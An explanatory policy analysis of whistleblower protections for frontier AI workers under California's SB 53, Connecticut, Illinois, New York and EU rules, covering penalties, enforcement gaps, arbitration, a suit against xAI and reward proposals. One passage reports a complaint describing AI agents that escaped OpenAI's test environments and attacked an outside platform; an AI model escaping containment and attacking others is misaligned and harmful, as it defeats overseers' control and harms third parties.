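In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the $1 million penalty is in section 22757.15 of the Business and Professions Code. It applies if a large frontier developer does any of the following:

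- fails to publish or transmit a document that "this chapter" requires
- makes a false statement about catastrophic risk or its framework
- fails to report a critical safety incident
- departs from its own framework

The list includes neither retaliation nor the lack of a reporting channel. "This chapter" refers to the transparency rules, while the whistleblower rules are in a separate chapter, in the Labor Code. The penalty also applies only to large developers, although the retaliation ban binds every frontier developer. *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a law firm's alert in National Law Review, makes the same distinction, with the Attorney General recovering penalties for transparency breaches and employees bringing their own lawsuits over retaliation.

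The $10,000 penalty applies to violations of section 1102.5. If a company fires an evaluator for reporting that it broke a promise in its framework, she can claim the penalty because she reported a violation of law. If she instead warned of a catastrophic danger that broke no law, only section 1107.1 protects her. That section sets no penalty for retaliation, but she can still recover her losses.

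SB 53 requires a large developer's published framework to cover internal governance. If the developer promises a reporting channel there and does not run it, it has departed from its framework and can face the $1 million penalty. If it falsely claims to have a working channel, it may also have made a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. This gives companies a reason to leave the channel out of the framework, even though publishing the details would help employees.

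### Who can act when nobody has been punished

Suppose a large frontier developer in San Francisco has 200 covered employees and no reporting channel. Nobody has tried to report anything, and the company hasn't punished anyone.

A covered employee could probably sue a company that fails to provide a reporting channel. Section 1107.1 contains both the duty to provide one and the retaliation ban, and a court may award attorney's fees for "a violation of this section". The employee may also petition for an injunction. The company could answer that the legislature meant these remedies only for retaliation, since the rules on proof and discipline make no sense for a missing channel. The employee's reading fits the text better, but she would have to sue her employer, normally in her own name, to get an anonymous reporting channel.

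She might also use California's Private Attorneys General Act (PAGA), which lets an employee who has suffered a Labor Code violation sue for civil penalties on the state's behalf. If the code sets no specific penalty, the default is generally $100 per affected employee per pay period. With 200 affected employees and 26 pay periods in a year, that comes to $520,000. The state would keep 65%, and the employees would get $910 each.

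PAGA claims also face obstacles. The employee must notify the company and the state's labour agency within a year of the violation, and the company may then be able to end the case by opening a channel within 33 days, though staff would then have the channel they wanted. The company could also argue that an employee who never tried to report was not harmed by the lack of a channel. PAGA excludes most claims about missing notices, so it would not help enforce SB 53's duty to inform staff of their rights.

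The Attorney General could enforce section 1107.1 through California's Unfair Competition Law, which treats a breach of almost any other law as an unfair business practice, although the section does not mention enforcement by that office. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a court can order the company to stop, and public prosecutors can recover up to $2,500 per violation. A 2023 law also lets public prosecutors enforce much of the Labor Code directly until 2029.

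Private groups can sue under the Unfair Competition Law if they have lost money or property. In November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies under it. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens by describing AI agents that escaped from OpenAI's test environments and attacked an outside platform. If the court lets the groups proceed, another group might use the law to sue a developer without a reporting channel, though it would have to show how the missing channel had cost it money.

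Connecticut's rule is much simpler. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's Act, the Attorney General can sue a company for not having a reporting channel, even if no one has suffered retaliation. The court can order the company to set one up, which matters far more than the $1,000 penalty, and an appeal does not suspend the order.

Illinois has the largest gap. The General Assembly set penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but left the whistleblower section off the list of violations. The Act also creates no private right of action. The Attorney General might argue that the yearly notice to staff is a document that a developer must "transmit" under the Act. That argument is stronger than in California, because Illinois put the whistleblower rules and the penalties in the same Act. But it would not apply to a company that sends the notices and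 has no reporting channel.

Enforcers also need to find out when a channel is missing or useless. None of the three states requires large developers to submit anything about how their channels work. Illinois's independent audits, which begin in 2028, will cover the transparency rules in section 10 of the Act but not the channel rules in section 20.

No state has told an agency to define a "reasonable" reporting process. California's Department of Technology reviews definitions each year, but its review does not cover the whistleblower rules. A judge will therefore probably be the first to decide what the word requires, and only after an employee sues.

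### What the sums mean to a large developer

At the $500 million revenue threshold for a large frontier developer, a company takes in about $57,000 an hour.

| Sum | Where it comes from | Time the company needs to take it in |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Connecticut's maximum per violation | About 1 minute |
| $10,000 | California's penalty under section 1102.5 | About 11 minutes |
| $520,000 | The PAGA example above | About 9 hours |
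| $1 million | SB 53's maximum for a transparency breach | About 18 hours |

The largest developers earn many times more, so their times are even shorter. Connecticut's total could be higher because its penalty applies "per violation". If a court counted each of 200 covered employees separately for each of 12 months without a channel, the maximum would be $2.4 million. The statute neither requires nor excludes that way of counting.

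The damages an employee can claim usually deter a company more than any of these penalties. Suppose a company unlawfully dismisses a researcher with a salary of $500,000, and she spends a year out of work and loses $750,000 in unvested equity. Her claim starts at $1.25 million before attorney's fees, and a jury might add punitive damages for especially bad conduct. The managers responsible would also have to give evidence about why they dismissed her.

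But damages compensate a person for harm, so they do little to deter a company from neglecting its reporting channel. An injunction is more useful against neglect because the company must then spend money on compliance and face the court again if it fails to comply.

Publicity can work faster than either. OpenAI abandoned its threat to former employees' equity within days of the first press reports in 2024. But publicity could not deter the company while nobody outside knew about the agreements. It is also unlikely to help when a company leaves its reporting hotline unanswered, because few people will hear about it.

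### How an anonymous reporter proves that her employer knew

Suppose an evaluator uses her company's anonymous portal to report a hidden test result. Six weeks later, her manager removes her from the team. To win a retaliation claim, she has to give up her anonymity and prove that she wrote the report and that somebody involved in the decision knew or suspected she had.

The first part is fairly easy if she prepared for it. She can produce the case number and password and open the exchange with the investigator. A dated copy given to her lawyer at the time is stronger evidence, because the company cannot suggest that a colleague lent her the password. Such a copy also helps if she reported to the Attorney General, who may not confirm receiving anything.

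Proving that the company knew who made the report is much harder, and the better the channel protects the whistleblower's identity, the more convincing the company's defence that nobody could have identified her. She can normally demand the company's internal messages only if her lawsuit survives the company's first attempt to have it thrown out. Until then, she may have little evidence except the timing of the alleged retaliation.

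SB 53 also lacks section 1102.5's protection for people whom an employer merely suspects of reporting. It bans retaliation against an employee "for disclosing" information, so an employee who lost her place on the team because her manager mistook her for the person who gave the warning might have no claim under SB 53.

An employee who thinks that managers are close to identifying her as the person who made a report can tell the investigator in writing that she made it. This creates a record that the company knew she was the source before it took any action against her. It also confirms what the managers only suspected, so she should take legal advice first.

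### Why people with good claims do not sue

Many employment contracts require workers to take disputes to a private arbitrator. SB 53 does not forbid these clauses, and California could not easily ban them, because federal law generally requires courts to enforce them. In 2023 a federal appeals court blocked a California law that would have stopped employers from making arbitration a condition of employment. An arbitrator can award damages, but the decision does not bind other companies. A worker can often still ask a court for a temporary order, and the arbitration clause does not bind the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner.

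Arbitration also complicates PAGA. In *Viking River Cruises v. Moriana* (2022), the US Supreme Court held that an employer can send an employee's individual PAGA claim to arbitration. In *Adolph v. Uber Technologies* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that the employee may still seek penalties in court for violations against her colleagues. The arbitration may delay that part of the case, and an arbitrator's finding that she suffered no violation could end it.

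A researcher can fear losing her immigration status more than she fears legal costs. Someone on an H-1B visa, a common work visa for engineers, generally has up to 60 days after losing her job to find another sponsor, change her status or leave the country. A retaliation claim can take years and doesn't extend that period. California forbids employers to threaten workers over their immigration status, but a worker can understand the risk without being threatened.

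An engineer whose equity vests evenly over four years would lose three-quarters of it if the company retaliated by dismissing her after one year. She could claim the value as damages, but she would have to prove what shares in a private company were worth, and she might wait years for the money. The company can also settle by letting her keep part of the equity in return for her silence about the dispute.

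Workers rarely won the early Sarbanes-Oxley cases that Moberly studied. The US Labor Department's later figures for its whistleblower programme, which covers more than 20 federal statutes, show a broadly similar pattern. Dismissal is the most common result, many other complaints end in settlement or withdrawal, and investigators decide only a few per cent in the worker's favour.

These figures make the system look somewhat worse than it is. Settlements may give workers much of what they wanted, and some of the strongest cases leave the department's statistics when workers take them to federal court. Filing is free, so the total includes many weak complaints. But the process is slow. In 2020 the department's inspector general found that investigations took about nine months on average, although the procedure that the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would adopt allows 60 days for the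 first findings.

The figures are a poor guide to claims under SB 53 or section 1102.5, because employees can take those claims straight to a state court. AI researchers can also afford better lawyers than most people who complain to the Labor Department. They may still decide to take a new job rather than spend the next three years on a lawsuit.

### What happens after California receives a report

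An employee who reports to the state takes a risk, yet the state may be unable to act on her report. The Institute for Law & AI finds that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if the reported danger breaks no law. The Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such dangers.

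The Attorney General can still pass the warning to other authorities. The office also showed, by suing OpenAI in November 2026, that it is willing to use general laws against an AI developer. But it sued four months after the Hugging Face intrusion, and a court may want more evidence before it stops a release that has harmed nobody.

Expertise is another constraint. Ganz and Koch report that the office announced it was hiring an AI expert. They argue that if someone claims a model can help build a bioweapon, officials must be able to understand the claim, test whether it is true and decide what to do. One expert could sort urgent warnings from weak ones, but testing the claim would require access to the model, specialists in biology and probably the company's cooperation.

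The Institute also criticises the lack of confidentiality requirements for reports to the state. SB 53 itself contains none, but it lets covered employees use an older whistleblower hotline, and section 1102.7 of the Labor Code requires the Attorney General to keep a caller's identity confidential during the initial review. That section does not clearly extend the requirement to later stages, when an investigator might need to question the company about facts that only a few people know. An employee who wants to stay anonymous should therefore leave out her name and any unnecessary details from the start.

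The first official figures, in a summary of covered employees' reports, are due on 1 January 2027, according to the California Attorney General's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's list of required reports. SB 53 requires the summary to cover only reports that the Attorney General has reviewed, so it may not show a backlog of unread warnings. It also leaves out reports by employees in other jobs, which section 1102.5 protects, and reports that employees made only to their companies.

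### New York's appeal to AI workers

On 17 September 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James urged workers who knew of "dangerous" or potentially unlawful conduct in AI development to report it to the state (Gurrieri, 2026, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*). According to Mondaq, her office accepts confidential complaints through a secure portal. The laws it cited include the RAISE Act, the SHIELD Act on data security, and the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers hacking.

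Workers should read section 740 before they use the portal, because under it they are normally expected to try telling their employer first. The exceptions include a reasonable fear that managers would destroy evidence. An engineer who accepts the Attorney General's invitation to report without considering this rule could put her protection at risk. The portal's instructions would be a good place to explain the rule.

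A Californian who uses New York's portal may fall outside SB 53, which probably covers reports only to California's own Attorney General. If she reports a violation of law, she can argue that New York's office is a "government or law enforcement agency" under section 1102.5, but she may have no protection if she reports only a danger.

New York is building more capacity to handle the reports it receives. On 17 November, two months after the state asked for reports, James announced a dedicated unit for AI safety, standards, enforcement and transparency, known as ASSET. It will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and give technical help to investigations across the office, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). The unit was still recruiting lawyers ten days after the announcement, according to Legal 500's *NYAG’s New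 ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026).

Governor Hochul has also established an AI research centre at Binghamton University. Its 80 researchers will test AI systems for safety and security, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*. But Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that they can study only what companies disclose publicly. Whistleblowers could tell the state what the centre cannot see, including problems with unreleased models. The Attorney General's lawyers would benefit from being able to consult the centre's scientists about these reports, provided that the people who sent them were protected.

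### The EU AI Office's reporting tool

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can use it anonymously and in any official EU language. The office can send follow-up questions through a secure inbox, so people can supply details missing from their first report.

Among these authorities, the AI Office most clearly combines expertise with legal power. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate their models, and fine them for breaking the AI Act. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines do not cover the duty to run a reporting channel, which national authorities enforce.

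Ganz and Koch suggest that American insiders may take their concerns to Europe if no American authority has comparable expertise. A researcher in San Francisco would run a serious risk in doing so. If her identity became known, she might have no protection under either SB 53, which does not list foreign regulators, or EU law, which would normally not govern her employment.

### Cases so far

By December 2026, no lawsuit or enforcement action under SB 53's whistleblower sections appears to have become public. Connecticut's retaliation rule had been in force for two months, and Illinois's had not yet taken effect. Disputes may be in arbitration or have ended in confidential settlements, so the lack of public cases does not show that companies are complying.

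The closest case is Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI, which relies on older California law. Kim filed it in a state court on 9 June 2026 (Berg, *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*, 2026). He is an engineer who had led work on research tools for the later stages of training. He went on to head an AI safety think tank (Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns*, 2026).

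Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?* describes Kim's allegations, which no court has tested. Kim says he repeatedly warned executives about releasing the chatbot Grok without proper safeguards, and that Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder and his supervisor, dismissed him in mid-September 2025 as he was preparing to present his safety findings. He wants compensatory and punitive damages, and a declaration that the companies broke California's whistleblower laws. Neither xAI nor its parent, SpaceX, had commented when the article appeared.

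SB 53 took effect more than three months after the dismissal, so Kim has to show that he reported violations of law. This may explain why his complaint stresses that the company's approach "virtually guaranteed" unlawful acts, including discrimination. He also alleges that Ba tried to avoid an EU-required audit by misrepresenting a model's metrics. That could be strong evidence of how xAI treated safety, but a report about EU law alone might not qualify under section 1102.5, which covers violations of federal, state and local law. Under SB 53, a covered employee who gave a similar warning about weapons of mass destruction could be protected without showing a violation of law, if the danger was grave enough.

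The case may also produce the first detailed public record of how a frontier developer responds to a safety complaint from its staff, though an early settlement could prevent that.

### Whether to reward whistleblowers

The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. Supporters of rewards argue that people who risk their careers should have a chance of compensation even if they never win a retaliation claim. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed a larger share of frauds in healthcare, where rewards are common, which gives this argument some support. In 2025, Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would offer rewards to people who report illegal exports of AI chips.

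The same formula would not work well with the frontier AI laws. The maximum SB 53 penalty for one violation is $1 million, so a 30% reward would be at most $300,000, a little over half the median annual pay that Gitau and colleagues cite for Anthropic's engineers. In Connecticut, the reward would be $300. People who warned of a danger that broke no law, or whose early warning prevented a violation, would get nothing because there would be no penalty to share.

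A state could instead pay a fixed sum from a public fund when a report leads to a significant safety improvement. Officials would then have to decide how much preventing a disaster was worth, and companies might dispute whether the report had made any difference. Legislators could start with a more modest measure, such as paying for employees to get independent legal advice before they report.

Critics fear that rewards would attract weak reports and encourage employees to bypass the company, which may be able to correct the problem sooner. The SEC partly addresses the second concern. If an employee reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC uses the date of her internal report, so she does not lose her place to someone who reports in the meantime. An AI programme would need a shorter period for imminent dangers. It would also have to discourage people from collecting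 evidence of a growing problem in the hope of a larger payment.

### Audits and larger fines

Audits would address the lack of inspection more directly. Illinois could expand the audits that begin in 2028 to cover its whistleblower section. The auditor could send test reports through the portal, much as Soltes did with companies' hotlines, and compare the number of real reports with the number that reached the board. California could require developers to file the same figures with the Attorney General each year.

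An auditor who reads real reports is one more person who might reveal a source. Most checks require only the dates and the test reports, but judging the quality of an investigation requires reading some real files. Someone outside the company could first remove names and identifying details from those files. The developer also chooses and pays its auditor, who may not want to lose the client. An agency could reduce this problem by assigning the auditor or repeating a few of the tests itself.

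Larger fines are easier to legislate. California could add the whistleblower rules to the list of violations that carry its $1 million penalty, and Illinois could do the same. Illinois already allows a penalty of $1,000 a day when a large developer operates without filing a required disclosure statement. The same penalty for a missing reporting channel would cost the company $365,000 a year. That is a small amount for a large developer, but the total would grow until it complied.

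Companies could reasonably object to a large fine for breaking a duty as vague as providing a "reasonable" process. The risk of such a fine might lead them to send every report to defensive lawyers, which would make the channel worse. Legislators could reserve the heaviest penalties for clear failures, such as having no channel or sending no monthly update. In disputes over the quality of a process, they could let a court order improvements first and fine the company only if it did not make them.
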